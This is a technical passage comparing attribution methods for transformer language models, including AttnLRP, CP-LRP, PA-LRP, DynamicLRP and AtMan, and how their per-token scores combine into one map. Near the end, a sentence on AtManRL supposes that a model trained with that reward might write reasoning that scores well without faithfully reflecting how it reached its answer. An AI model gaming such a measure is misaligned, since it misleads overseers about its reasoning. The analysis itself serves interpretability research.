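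The difference can change which token ranks highest. The product rule sends half of each score's relevance to the token's key and half to the query. If keys and values pass all their relevance on to their tokens, the two tokens' combined shares are 0.123 and 0.6 with the first pair of scores, and 0.4 and 0.323 with the second.

Whether this happens in a real network depends on where the shift comes from. If it comes from a bias parameter added to every key, the linear rule assigns the extra relevance to that parameter, and the tokens' scores stay the same. If it comes from a feature that all the token vectors share, the extra relevance goes to the tokens. Readers cannot tell from the map alone which of these has happened.

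*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) had already used a similar construction to test attribution methods. It adds a constant vector to every input of a network and changes the first layer's bias to cancel it, so the predictions and gradients stay the same. A method that multiplies gradients by inputs can still give different scores, because the inputs have changed. The same problem can affect AttnLRP's softmax rule.

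### Leaving the softmax out

CP-LRP (conservative propagation LRP) is a version of LRP for transformers that Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values. In the two-token example, the tokens receive 0.8 and 1.2 for both pairs of attention scores. These add up to 2, with nothing left for a bias term.

The drawback of CP-LRP is that it assigns no relevance to queries and keys. It therefore gives a word no credit for influencing where the model attends, which can matter even if the model copies no content from that word. Achtibat and colleagues argue that leaving out this effect makes the explanations less faithful, and it also rules out using CP-LRP to study the neurons that produce queries and keys.

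In one example, the model is asked how high climbers got on Everest in 1922. It has already written "8,", and both methods are used to explain the next token, "3". AttnLRP highlights the correct token in the passage most strongly, while CP-LRP concentrates on the token that marks the start of the text and also highlights irrelevant words such as "attracts". In another example, which asks what country Normandy is in, CP-LRP gives its highest score to "Normandy" and AttnLRP to "France". These are two hand-picked heatmaps, and a faithful explanation may well include a word from the question, such as "Normandy".

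An ablation in the AttnLRP paper is more informative. It starts with CP-LRP and replaces its rules one group at a time. For LLaMA 2 7B, the test was two-order deletion on Wikipedia text. For Mixtral 8x7B, which routes each token to a few of several feed-forward "experts", the measure was how often the highest-scored token lay inside the labelled SQuAD answer.

| Rules | LLaMA 2, deletion test | Mixtral, top token in answer |
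|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 7.85 | 0.50 |
| AttnLRP in attention | 9.49 | 0.70 |
| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 10.93 | 0.78 |
| Also in expert routing | – | 0.96 |

Only about half of the improvement comes from attention, and the rest comes from other products in the network. The original work on CP-LRP did not cover these other products, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP to them by analogy, treating one factor as a constant. The table therefore supports AttnLRP's treatment of products more clearly than the softmax rule. On Flan-T5-XL, which has neither gated blocks nor routing, the proportion rose only from 0.90 to 0.94.

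The choice between AttnLRP's attention rule and CP-LRP's sometimes makes little difference. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied both rules to models of biological cells. In one model, STATE, the two rules gave rankings that correlated at 0.999 for relevance within the same cell and 0.946 across all cells. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend bypassing the softmax if speed is a priority, since the loss in faithfulness is minimal.

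### Equivalent networks and leave-one-out scores

A stronger challenge comes from You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*. They compare AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores, which measure how far the output falls when one token is missing:

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

These scores depend only on the function the network computes, while LRP scores also depend on the steps used to compute it. For example, 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 whichever pair we multiply first, but the order changes how LRP's halving rule divides the 24. If we multiply 2 by 3 first, the 4 receives 12, and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If we multiply 3 by 4 first, the 2 receives 12, and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. The three numbers have equal leave-one-out scores in either order, because setting any of them to zero reduces the output by 24.

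To test this on real inputs, You and colleagues built two small attention networks that recognise handwritten digits. The networks had the same weights and no softmax, but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. Both classified 85% of the digits correctly. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, although the networks computed the same function. The two sets of scores had correlations of 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores.

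Integrated Gradients gave the two networks identical scores, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore give equivalent networks the same scores and still predict poorly what happens when an input is removed.

The softmax between the two products in ordinary attention prevents this regrouping, as You et al. acknowledge. The gated blocks in LLaMA are a more realistic case. They multiply a vector $u$ by $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$, which equals $z$ times the sigmoid of $z$. AttnLRP treats SiLU as a single activation, so $z$ and $u$ each receive half of the relevance. If the code multiplied $z$ by $u$ first and then by the sigmoid, the same rules would give three-quarters to $z$ and one-quarter to $u$.

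The shares therefore partly reflect a convention, though the scores can still be useful because everyone who analyses LLaMA can agree to treat SiLU in the same way. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* similarly notes that LRP gives equivalent networks equal scores only with standard rules on particular families of architecture, and that special-purpose rules can break this property. LRP can also give a non-zero score to an input that has no effect on the output.

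On BERT, You et al. next compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP, using single sentences from film reviews (SST) and longer reviews (IMDB). They removed each token by masking attention to it. The table below also includes their scores on the two-order deletion test.

| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, deletion score | IMDB, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB, deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
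| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out far better than AttnLRP does on short sentences, but the difference almost disappears on longer reviews. You et al. suggest this is because longer texts contain more features that vary together.

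They also switched off the softmax rule in one layer at a time and in growing groups of layers. Agreement improved most when they did this in BERT's middle and later layers. On SST, changing a single layer helped most around layers 6 and 10 of 12. AttnLRP's treatment of attention was sometimes better in earlier layers.

One of their explanations is that a local approximation fails when attention scores are large but similar. The weights are then nearly equal, and the effect of a small change in the scores is a poor guide to the effect of removing a token. They also argue that when all the scores are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly, even if every input is close to zero. This is less convincing, because AttnLRP's softmax rule multiplies by the score, so scores near zero receive almost no relevance.

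The two-token example also shows why agreement with leave-one-out is a demanding test. Masking the first token moves all the attention to the second and raises the output from 2 to 6. Masking the second lowers the output to 1, so the leave-one-out scores are −4 and 1. CP-LRP gives 0.8 and 1.2, and AttnLRP gives the first token a positive share whose size depends on the attention scores. Both methods therefore score the first token as positive, while leave-one-out scores it as negative. They differ because LRP divides up the output that the model produced, whereas removing a token increases the attention weights on the remaining tokens.

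Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. On IMDB, its deletion score is less than half that of either LRP method, and it shares the deletion test's problems with repeated information and unusual inputs. AttnLRP's poor agreement with leave-one-out is a good reason not to use AttnLRP to predict what happens when one word is missing, but it does not show that CP-LRP gives the better explanation overall. The comparison also used BERT, which is an encoder, and did not include a model that generates text.

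They suggest propagating relevance through a whole attention block at once, so that the order of multiplication inside it no longer matters, but they do not propose a finished fix.

### Relevance for positions

Transformers need a positional encoding, a signal that represents token order. Some models add a position vector to each token's embedding. LLaMA uses rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) object that AttnLRP and earlier versions of LRP give positional encodings no relevance of their own.

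PA-LRP treats each input as a pair of token and position. Where a model adds the token embedding and the position vector, the linear rule divides the relevance between them in proportion to their contributions. If the embedding contributes 3 to one entry and the position contributes 1, a relevance of 8 is split into 6 for the embedding and 2 for the position. For rotary encoding, PA-LRP treats the rotation as a factor in a product and assigns it half of the relevance arriving at each rotated query and key. It collects this positional relevance separately in every layer, then adds it to the score of the token at that position.

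Bakish and colleagues prove that ignoring position vectors breaks conservation in models that add them to the embeddings. Their proof does not cover rotary encoding, but they use a simplified example to argue that existing rules explain position-dependent behaviour poorly in that case.

They tested LLaMA 3 8B without further training, on multiple-choice questions and next-token prediction. One measure follows the model's output as tokens are perturbed and gives higher values to better maps. The other measures squared error, so lower is better. These are the results from one of their two perturbation tests:

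| Measure | AttnLRP | Positions only | PA-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, output (higher is better) | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| Multiple choice, error (lower is better) | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| Next token, output (higher is better) | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
| Next token, error (lower is better) | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

Relevance from positions alone does about as well as AttnLRP, which suggests that positional relevance carries information. Combining the two gives slightly better scores. For next-token prediction, the task closest to explaining generated text, the first measure improves by only about half a percent.

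PA-LRP also adds up only positive contributions, so that negative ones in some layers do not cancel positional relevance found in others, and this may explain much of its gain. Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP without this step on a LLaMA 2 model that they had trained on film reviews. The output measure fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779, and this version did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four measures they reported. The positional rules therefore seem to help mainly when combined with this way of adding up the scores.

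Keeping only positive contributions also means that the scores no longer add up to the generated word's logit and cannot show which tokens lowered it. This may be acceptable for finding the strongest supporting tokens, but probably not for comparing two possible answers.

### LXT and DynamicLRP

*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers* documents LXT, the library that implements AttnLRP. The library has an efficient version and a slower one that shows the mathematics explicitly. Besides token scores, it returns relevance for every neuron as a by-product.

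Achtibat and colleagues used these neuron scores to explain why a small model, Phi-1.5, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One relevant neuron responded to texts about cold temperatures. When they switched it off and strongly amplified one associated with sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". This result supports their interpretation of the two neurons, although amplifying the sweets neuron may account for most of the change.

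One AttnLRP map takes about as much computation as a backward pass, and this does not grow with the number of tokens the way it does for token-by-token perturbation. With checkpointing, which saves memory by recomputing some activations, a map takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and memory grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, a 70-billion-parameter model with a context of 4,096 tokens needed more memory than four 40-gigabyte graphics processors could supply. The researchers also had to switch off flash attention, a faster implementation, because it does not expose the attention weights.

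LXT changes how some model components behave during the backward pass, so supporting a new architecture takes extra work. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) lists the supported models as Llama 2 and 3, Gemma 3, Qwen 2 and 3, BERT, GPT-2 and vision transformers. Arras and colleagues, two of whom also worked on AttnLRP, earlier proposed a simpler and faster implementation that gets the same scores from a modified gradient calculation.

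Lee and Millan Arias's DynamicLRP instead attaches rules to basic operations such as addition and matrix multiplication. Deep-learning software already records these operations in a computation graph to calculate gradients. New architectures usually combine the same operations in new ways, so they should need no new rules.

The graph stores only the values needed to compute gradients. The gradient of $a + b$ with respect to either number is 1, so the software does not keep $a$ and $b$, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance. DynamicLRP therefore creates a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backwards until it reaches an operation with stored values. It recomputes $a$ and $b$ from those values, divides the relevance at the addition and then applies the postponed steps.

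DynamicLRP's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the computation graphs of 15 models, including Llama 3.2 1B, the speech model Whisper and Mamba, which is not a transformer. This coverage measures only how many operations have a rule, not whether the resulting map is faithful.

The rules can also differ from those in AttnLRP. Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance at an addition in proportion to absolute values. If 6 and −2 are added and their sum has a relevance of 4, they receive 3 and 1, whereas the linear rule would give them 6 and −2. Both rules conserve the total, but using absolute values hides that the −2 reduced the sum. Working with basic operations may also make the scores more sensitive to details of the code, such as whether SiLU appears as one operation or two.

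On an image transformer, DynamicLRP matched AttnLRP's deletion score of 1.46. It processed 9.74 images per second, compared with 6.02 for AttnLRP, but used 1.6 gigabytes of memory, compared with 0.96. For this comparison, Lee and Millan Arias skipped the softmax and sent relevance only through the last product in attention. Their text experiments used RoBERTa-large and Flan-T5-large on SQuAD questions, and Flan-T5's highest-scored token lay inside the labelled answer 95% of the time. They did not test the faithfulness of the maps on a decoder-only language model.

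Anyone choosing between the two for a chatbot therefore has more direct evidence for LXT. Its documentation describes LRP as a patented technology that is free only for personal and scientific use, so companies would need to check the licence first.

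## What does AtMan score when it suppresses a token?

AtMan tests each token by weakening the attention to it. This takes only forward passes, so it does not have to store the intermediate values that AttnLRP needs for its backward pass.

### Weakening one token at a time

Deiseroth and colleagues first run the model normally over the context and the target, and record the target's cross-entropy loss. For a single token this is minus its log-probability, so a loss of 0 means the model was certain of it. For a longer target they average the losses of its tokens. They then pick a context token $i$ and scale down every attention score that points to it:

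$$\tilde H_{ji} = (1-f)\,H_{ji}$$

Here $H_{ji}$ is the score, before the softmax, between the query at position $j$ and the key at token $i$. The same scaling applies in every head and every layer. With their setting of $f = 0.9$, each of these scores shrinks to a tenth of its value. They run the model again, and the rise in loss is the token's AtMan score:

$$\mathrm{score}_i = L_{\text{token } i \text{ suppressed}} - L_{\text{original}}$$

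Repeating this for all $n$ context tokens takes $n$ extra forward passes.

In Deiseroth and colleagues' example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. "Burgers" gets the highest score, which the paper gives as 14.2. However, the diagram lists 14.2 in the same cross-entropy column as 1.72, so it is probably the loss after suppression, and the rise is about 12.5. The column's other five values lie between 0.89 and 2.29, so "burgers" comes first by a wide margin on either reading. Two of those five are below 1.72, which, if they are also losses after suppression, means that suppressing those tokens made "fries" more likely.

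AtMan scores can therefore be negative, unlike those of rollout. Aleph Alpha, the German company where three of AtMan's developers worked, offers the method in its products and gives an example with two prompts. When the model completes "I am French. My favourite food is" with "cheese", the word "French" scores 1.214. When the prompt becomes "I am French and a programmer. My favourite food is", the model writes "pizza", and "French" scores −1.025, which means that suppressing "French" would make "pizza" about 2.8 times as probable.

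Suppressing a token can also steer what a model writes. In an example from Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)*, the prompt describes someone who likes soccer and basketball, and the model continues that he will play soccer today. With "soccer" suppressed, the model writes that he plays basketball with his friends. This is a single chosen example, but it shows that the model can still write a sensible sentence under suppression.

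### What suppression leaves in place

AtMan scales the token's attention scores but keeps the token in the input and does not change its value vectors. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that this avoids feeding the model strange inputs, a known weakness of methods that delete or replace words. The argument is only partly convincing because, although the text stays natural, the model was not trained with attention scores scaled in this way, so its internal states may still be unusual.

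Suppression also cannot block the residual connection. The model predicts "fries" at the position of "and", and the residual connection carries the vector for "and" up through that position regardless of the attention scores. AtMan may therefore understate the influence of the token just before the target. For every answer token after the first, this preceding token is one the model has just generated.

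In the upper layers, a position's vector also contains information from earlier tokens. Suppressing "burgers" therefore hides some of the information from "Ben likes to eat" stored at that position, and AtMan attributes the effect to "burgers". Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge relying on the common assumption that the model processes a token's information mainly at the token's own position. Rollout was designed for cases where this assumption fails.

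The AtMan paper also tests suppressing tokens in only one layer at a time, using images. Layers in the second half of the network had more effect, but no single layer gave results as good as suppressing tokens in all of them. The paper suggests that residual connections may carry the information past a single altered layer, so suppression needs a "critical mass" of layers to work.

### When the attention score is negative

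Multiplying a score by 0.1 moves it towards zero. This lowers a positive score but raises a negative one, so the formula can increase the attention to the token it is supposed to suppress.

Suppose a position has attention scores of 2, 0 and −1 for three tokens. The table shows the attention weights after suppressing each token in turn, first with AtMan's multiplication and then with an alternative that adds $\log 0.1$, about −2.3, to the score:

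| Suppressed token | Weights after multiplying by 0.1 | Weights after adding log 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 |
| First | 0.47, 0.39, 0.14 | 0.35, 0.47, 0.17 |
| Second | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.94, 0.01, 0.05 |
| Third | 0.80, 0.11, 0.10 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 |

Multiplying the first token's score by a tenth lowers its weight from 0.84 to 0.47, as intended. Doing the same to the second token has no effect, because its score is zero. For the third token, the weight more than doubles, from 0.04 to 0.10. The increase is proportionally larger for tokens that received almost no attention from the head. If the third score were −10, its weight would rise from about 0.000005 to 0.04.

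A high AtMan score can therefore mean either that the model lost information it needed or that it received more of an irrelevant token it had been ignoring. The score alone does not show which happened.

AtMan's result also depends on adding the same constant to every attention score, which doesn't affect the model's output. In the two-token head used earlier to test AttnLRP, scores of 1.386 and 0 give the same weights as scores of 0 and −1.386. Suppressing the first token raises the head's output from 2 to 3.3 with the first pair of scores, but changes nothing with the second. AttnLRP's softmax rule has a similar problem because it multiplies by the same scores.

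Adding $\log 0.1$ avoids both difficulties. It multiplies the token's share by 0.1 relative to every other token, so it always lowers the weight, and adding the same constant to all the scores makes no difference. Deiseroth and colleagues considered this alternative in their appendix because they had noticed that scaling a score to zero does not remove a token. They do not mention negative scores. They thought the additive version worked more naturally in principle. On images, it slightly improved single-token suppression but slightly worsened the version that suppresses similar tokens together, and they kept the multiplication.

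By default, Aleph Alpha's commercial version adds the logarithm of a control factor of 0.1 to the scores, according to *Explanation*, the reference page for its programming interface. Users can switch to a formula that shifts the scores in a row by the lowest one before multiplying. The formula has two consecutive minus signs, so its exact meaning is unclear. If it subtracts the lowest score, no score will be below zero and suppression can no longer raise a token's weight, though it will leave the least-attended token unchanged.

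It is hard to tell how much the negative scores affect AtMan's published results. AtMan does well at finding labelled answers in SQuAD, so the problem cannot make every attribution map wrong. But the additive formula is the better choice for implementing AtMan, at least for single tokens, because it actually reduces attention to the suppressed token.

### Information that appears more than once

Like the deletion test, single-token suppression can miss a fact that a document states twice. When AtMan suppresses one mention, the model still gets the fact from the other, so both mentions get low scores.

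The problem is worse with images, because a single object usually covers several patches. Deiseroth and colleagues therefore suppress a token together with others like it, which they call correlated token suppression. They compare the tokens' embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If $s_{ik}$ is the similarity between the chosen token $i$ and another token $k$, their formula multiplies the attention scores for $k$ by

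$$1 - f s_{ik} \quad \text{if } s_{ik} \ge \kappa, \qquad \text{and by } 1 \text{ otherwise}$$

where $\kappa = 0.7$ is the similarity threshold. The chosen token has a similarity of 1 to itself, so its multiplier is 0.1. A token with a similarity of 0.8 gets a multiplier of 0.28, and one with a similarity of 0.6 keeps its original scores. They calculate the similarities once, from the initial embeddings, and use the same multipliers in every layer.

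On photographs from OpenImages, a dataset with labelled objects, correlated suppression, which suppresses similar patches together, gave clearly better precision and recall than single-token suppression. The maps from single-token suppression only occasionally marked the object and often highlighted a patch at its edge. In the paper's example pictures, correlated suppression removed this effect.

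The similarity measure is harder to justify for text than for images. It suits the image model because the model's image encoder learned to place related images close together. In text, two copies of the same word have very similar embeddings, but "the 2nd of November" and "2-11-43" share few tokens, and their similarity may fall below the threshold. Deiseroth and colleagues suggest that a text embedding model such as BERT might provide better similarities.

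AtMan gives two copies of the same token identical scores if the embeddings contain no information about position. Both copies then have the same similarities to every other token, so AtMan suppresses the same tokens for each. If "November" appears in two sentences, the map can show that the word mattered, but not which sentence the model relied on.

The AtMan paper chose $f = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.7$ by testing a range of values on a random sample of OpenImages, and used the same settings for text. It also reports that masking tokens entirely always did worse than its gentler suppression. But it says the masking condition "multiplies 1 − f", which would leave tokens partly visible at most settings. The comparison may therefore show the benefit of suppressing similar tokens together rather than any disadvantage of full masking.

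### Suppressing whole chunks of text

AtMan can also suppress a phrase, sentence or paragraph in a single pass, which gives one score for the chunk. All the chunk's tokens lose attention together, so this handles repetition within the chunk, but it does not help when the same fact appears in two different chunks.

Deiseroth and colleagues demonstrated this on an employment contract of around 500 tokens. They split the text at full stops, commas, line breaks and the word "and", which produced about 50 chunks and so required about 50 suppressed passes instead of 500. They then asked four questions:

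| Question | Target | Relevant text |
|---|---|---|
| What is the pay per hour? | $10.00 | A wage of $10 per hour |
| What is the date on the contract, in dd-mm-yy format? | 2-11-43 | 2nd day of November in the year 1943 |
| Which country is this contract based upon? | United States | The laws of the state of Michigan |
| How many wheels does a bike have? | Two | None |

AtMan highlighted the relevant chunks for the first three questions. The second and third required more than finding a matching word, because the model had to convert the date and know that Michigan is in the United States. For the fourth question, Deiseroth and colleagues report that the method was not misled by text that did not contain the answer. One contract is too little evidence to show how often this works, but checking a highlighted phrase against the document is easier than interpreting scores for 500 tokens.

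Aleph Alpha's software scores long texts in chunks by default. Unless the user specifies a chunk size, it tries to choose one that gives about 30 scores, which might mean single words for a short prompt and sentences for a long document.

### A score for every answer token

A teacher-forced pass over the prompt and the answer gives a loss for each answer token. Each pass that suppresses a token also gives these losses, so AtMan can compare the losses token by token before averaging them.

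The following invented numbers show what might happen when a model has translated "The dog is black" and AtMan suppresses "black":

| | Le | chien | est | noir | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Loss with "black" suppressed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.95 |
| Rise | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 0.70 |

The four rises form the column for "black" in the attribution table. For answers of several tokens, Deiseroth and colleagues report only the average, but computing the separate values takes no additional passes. Suppressing each of the other prompt tokens in turn fills the remaining prompt columns.

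To fill the generated-prefix columns, AtMan must also suppress the answer's own tokens. Because of the causal mask, this can change only later predictions. Suppressing "chien" leaves the losses for "Le" and "chien" the same but may raise those for "est" and "noir".

According to its documentation, *Source code for aleph_alpha_client.explanation*, Aleph Alpha's Python library returns one map for the whole target by default, but users can request a map for each target token. The per-token maps include scores for the part of the target that came before that token.

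Each pass also produces probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so AtMan can compare several candidate next words without rerunning the model. Chefer's gradient method needs a new backward pass for each word. After "This is a picture of", for example, one set of suppressed passes can explain both "bear" and "couch". This works only when the candidates follow the same text, because a different earlier word would change the context.

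The passes also give losses for the words in the prompt, and Deiseroth and colleagues use these with images. When a model counted two animals in a picture, the map for its answer, "two", did not highlight them, but the map for the word "animals" in the question did. In another example, about whether a man was riding a horse, the maps at two positions in the question highlighted the man and his bicycle. These maps may show where the model connected words to the picture, but the researchers concede that it is often unclear which position should contain the explanation. If we search the positions until one gives a sensible map, we can easily mistake a chance match for an explanation.

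### Memory and running time

Deiseroth and colleagues compared the memory use of AtMan and the gradient method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf on one 80 GB A100 GPU, with contexts of 128 to 1,024 tokens. AtMan used about as much memory as a normal forward pass, and its memory use rose only slightly with longer contexts. Chefer's method needed more than twice as much and ran out of memory on longer contexts and larger models.

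AtMan was far slower than Chefer's method when it ran one pass at a time. For models of 6 to 17 billion parameters, Deiseroth and colleagues plot AtMan's run time on an axis that goes up to 400 seconds and Chefer's on one that goes up to 2 seconds. AtMan runs one suppressed pass for each token, so a context of 1,024 tokens takes 1,024 passes, and longer contexts also make each pass slower.

The passes do not depend on one another, so they can run in parallel. In a more realistic test, Deiseroth and colleagues scored the 144 image tokens in a prompt of about 165 tokens. They ran 16 passes at a time and split the model into four stages that could work simultaneously. AtMan took 1 to 3 seconds, still about ten times as long as Chefer's method. More processors would shorten the wait, but the total computation would stay the same.

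Chefer's method still did not fit a 34-billion-parameter model into 80 gigabytes, even when gradients were stored only for the attention tensors. The AtMan paper does not mention using checkpointing, which AttnLRP uses and which might have narrowed the gap. It also cautions that its experiments used the other methods' code largely as found and may have missed possible improvements.

AtMan's lower memory use is still useful in practice. The example scripts in Deiseroth and colleagues' code repository specify an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card, for running AtMan on an image and text model, but an A100 for running Chefer's method on the same model. Deiseroth and colleagues estimate that LIME and SHAP, two older methods that also perturb the input, would need several hundred thousand forward passes, compared with AtMan's one per token.

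### Later uses

Aleph Alpha's *Explainability* recommends AtMan for detecting hallucinations, which are plausible but false or unsupported statements. The documentation treats an answer as a hallucination if suppressing the supplied document hardly changes the answer's probability, and assumes the answer came from the document if the document has a large positive score.

The test is more useful for finding answers that need checking than for deciding whether they are true. A low score suggests that the answer did not depend on the document, but the model may have answered correctly from its training. In Aleph Alpha's own example, the model ignores the context and answers from world knowledge. The score can also be low when the document states the fact twice, because the company's software does not suppress similar tokens together unless the user sets a threshold. An answer can score high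 even if the model misread the document.

*AtManRL* (2026) uses attention manipulation to train models rather than only explain them. It learns an additive attention mask that identifies which tokens in a model's written reasoning are crucial for a correct answer. It then rewards the model both for answering correctly and for reasoning that influences its answer. The experiments used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice knowledge questions. A learned mask can act on many tokens at once, so it could in principle capture combinations that AtMan misses when it suppresses tokens one by one. However, a model trained this way might learn to write reasoning that scores highly on this measure but is no more faithful an account of how it reached the answer.

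## How do per-step scores become one map?

An attribution table for a long answer is hard to read. With 1,000 prompt tokens and 200 answer tokens, the prompt columns alone contain 200,000 scores. The obvious way to get a single map is to sum or average each column. The result is easiest to interpret if it equals the map the same method would give with the whole answer as its target.

The two are equal when the method is linear in the target score. Suppose the target score for the whole answer is the sum of the scores $F_1, \dots, F_T$ of its $T$ tokens, and $\phi_i(F)$ is the attribution of context token $i$ for target score $F$. Linearity means that

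$$\phi_i(F_1 + \cdots + F_T) = \phi_i(F_1) + \cdots + \phi_i(F_T)$$

and that dividing the target score by $T$ divides every attribution by $T$, so the same holds for means. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, list linearity among the theoretical properties of Shapley values. Feature ablation, which replaces one input at a time and measures the change in the target score, is also linear.

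### AttnLRP: one backward pass for all the logits

In AttnLRP, each neuron divides the relevance it receives in proportions that depend only on the forward pass. In the earlier linear layer, a relevance of 5 gave the two inputs 6 and −2. If that relevance came from one generated token's logit and the neuron receives another 2.5 from a second token's logit, the inputs receive a further 3 and −1. Propagating the combined 7.5 gives them 9 and −3, the sum of the separate results.

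The other rules that Achtibat and colleagues derive work the same way. The softmax is a non-linear function of the attention scores, but its rule only multiplies the incoming relevances by fixed numbers and adds them. The whole backward pass is therefore a linear operation $B$ on the starting relevance. If $r_t$ is the starting relevance for answer token $t$, then

$$B(r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T) = B(r_1) + B(r_2) + \cdots + B(r_T)$$

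To explain a whole answer, we run the model once with teacher forcing, then run one backward pass from the logits of all the answer tokens together. Apart from rounding, the result equals the column sums of the full attribution table. It includes scores for the generated tokens, which we delete to get the row attribution. Even with this equality, we still have to decide how to credit a prompt token that acts through a generated one.

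### AtMan: the mean of the changes

AtMan needs only one line of algebra. If $L_t$ is the loss of answer token $t$ and $L_t^{(i)}$ is its loss when context token $i$ is suppressed, then

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{T}\sum_t L_t = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \left(L_t^{(i)} - L_t\right)$$

When AtMan suppresses a token, the change in the mean loss over the answer equals the mean of the changes in loss at each step. This also holds when AtMan suppresses similar tokens together, because the choice of tokens to suppress does not depend on the target.

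Deiseroth and colleagues define the loss as a sum over target tokens in an equation but describe it as an average in the text. The choice does not affect how prompt tokens rank within one answer, but it does affect comparisons between answers. In the earlier translation example, suppressing "black" raised the loss of "noir" by 2.8 and left the other three losses unchanged. The summed loss therefore rose by 2.8, making the whole answer about 16 times less probable, while the mean rose by 0.70. If "noir" were part of a 40-token answer and no other loss changed, the sum would still rise by 2.8 but the mean would rise by only 0.07. A threshold on the mean could therefore miss a prompt token that decided one important word in a long answer.

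Deiseroth and colleagues call the map for a whole completion a "global explanation" and suggest reading it as the model's general focus, though the map covers only one answer to one prompt.

### Rollout: an average of positions

Rollout has no target score to determine how its rows combine into one map of the whole answer, so the analyst has to choose how to weight the rows.

The earlier two-layer example shows the effect if we treat "The dog" as the prompt and "is black" as the answer. The row for "is" gives 0.40 to "The" and 0.60 to "dog". The row for "black" gives 0.19 to "The", 0.32 to "dog" and 0.49 to the generated word "is". Averaging the prompt columns gives 0.30 for "The" and 0.46 for "dog". The prompt receives a total of 1 in the row for "is" but only 0.51 in the row for "black", so "is" has about twice as much influence on the average. Rescaling both rows to sum to one over the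 prompt before averaging gives 0.39 and 0.61 instead, and the method provides no reason to prefer either version.

Once the analyst has chosen the weights, the calculation is simple. We put the weights in a row vector $w$, with an entry for each position that predicts an answer token and zeros elsewhere, and multiply it by the mixed matrices:

$$w R^{(L)} R^{(L-1)} \cdots R^{(1)}$$

This gives the weighted average of the rows without computing the full rollout matrix. In the random-walk picture, the walk starts from a randomly chosen answer position. In a deep decoder, the rows can be so similar that the weights hardly matter.

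### When normalising reverses the ranking

Researchers may want to divide each row by its total before averaging, so that every answer token counts equally. Suppose a prompt contains the tokens "Paris" and "July", and the answer contains "Louvre" and "hot". The scores are invented:

| | Paris | July |
|---|---|---|
| Row for "Louvre" | 8 | 2 |
| Row for "hot" | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Sum of the rows | 8.1 | 2.9 |
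| "Louvre" row, normalised | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "hot" row, normalised | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Mean of the normalised rows | 0.45 | 0.55 |

"Paris" ranks first in the raw sum, but "July" ranks first after normalisation. The raw sum explains the two target scores added together, and the "Louvre" row dominates it because that row's scores are larger. Normalisation gives the "hot" row the same weight as the "Louvre" row.

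Dividing a row by its total has the same effect as dividing that token's target score by the same number. The normalised map therefore explains a weighted sum of target scores, with weights that come from the attribution method. Normalised maps from two methods may explain different weighted sums, even if both methods began with the same target scores.

Normalisation also enlarges rows in which no token mattered much. If suppressing two prompt tokens in turn with AtMan raises the loss on a comma by 0.001 and 0.003, the normalised scores are 0.25 and 0.75. The comma then counts as much as a name whose loss rose by several units. With signed scores, a row's total can be close to zero even when its entries are large. Scores of 5 and −4.9, for example, become 50 and −49 when divided by their sum. Dividing by the sum of absolute values avoids this problem but still changes how much each row counts.

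AttnLRP offers a tidier way to weight answer tokens equally. Achtibat and colleagues require only that the starting relevance be proportional to the output, so each step can start with a relevance of 1 instead of the logit. Each step then distributes a total of 1, including the part that bias terms absorb, and one backward pass still gives the exact sum of the per-step scores. If a logit is negative, though, replacing it with 1 reverses the signs of that step's scores.

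Normalising matters much less when the row totals are similar. In the Dutch translation by Sarti and colleagues, the totals over the five English words range from 0.44 to 0.57. Adding the rows gives 0.62 for "her", 0.60 for "job", 0.59 for "loses", 0.45 for "teacher" and 0.27 for "The". Normalising over the English words first gives the same order. Taking the largest score in each column instead puts "loses" first, because it had a strong effect on a single Dutch word.

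### Negative scores, absolute values and vector norms

A prompt token can support one part of an answer and count against another. Adding signed scores lets these effects cancel. Setting negative scores to zero or taking absolute values before adding prevents this.

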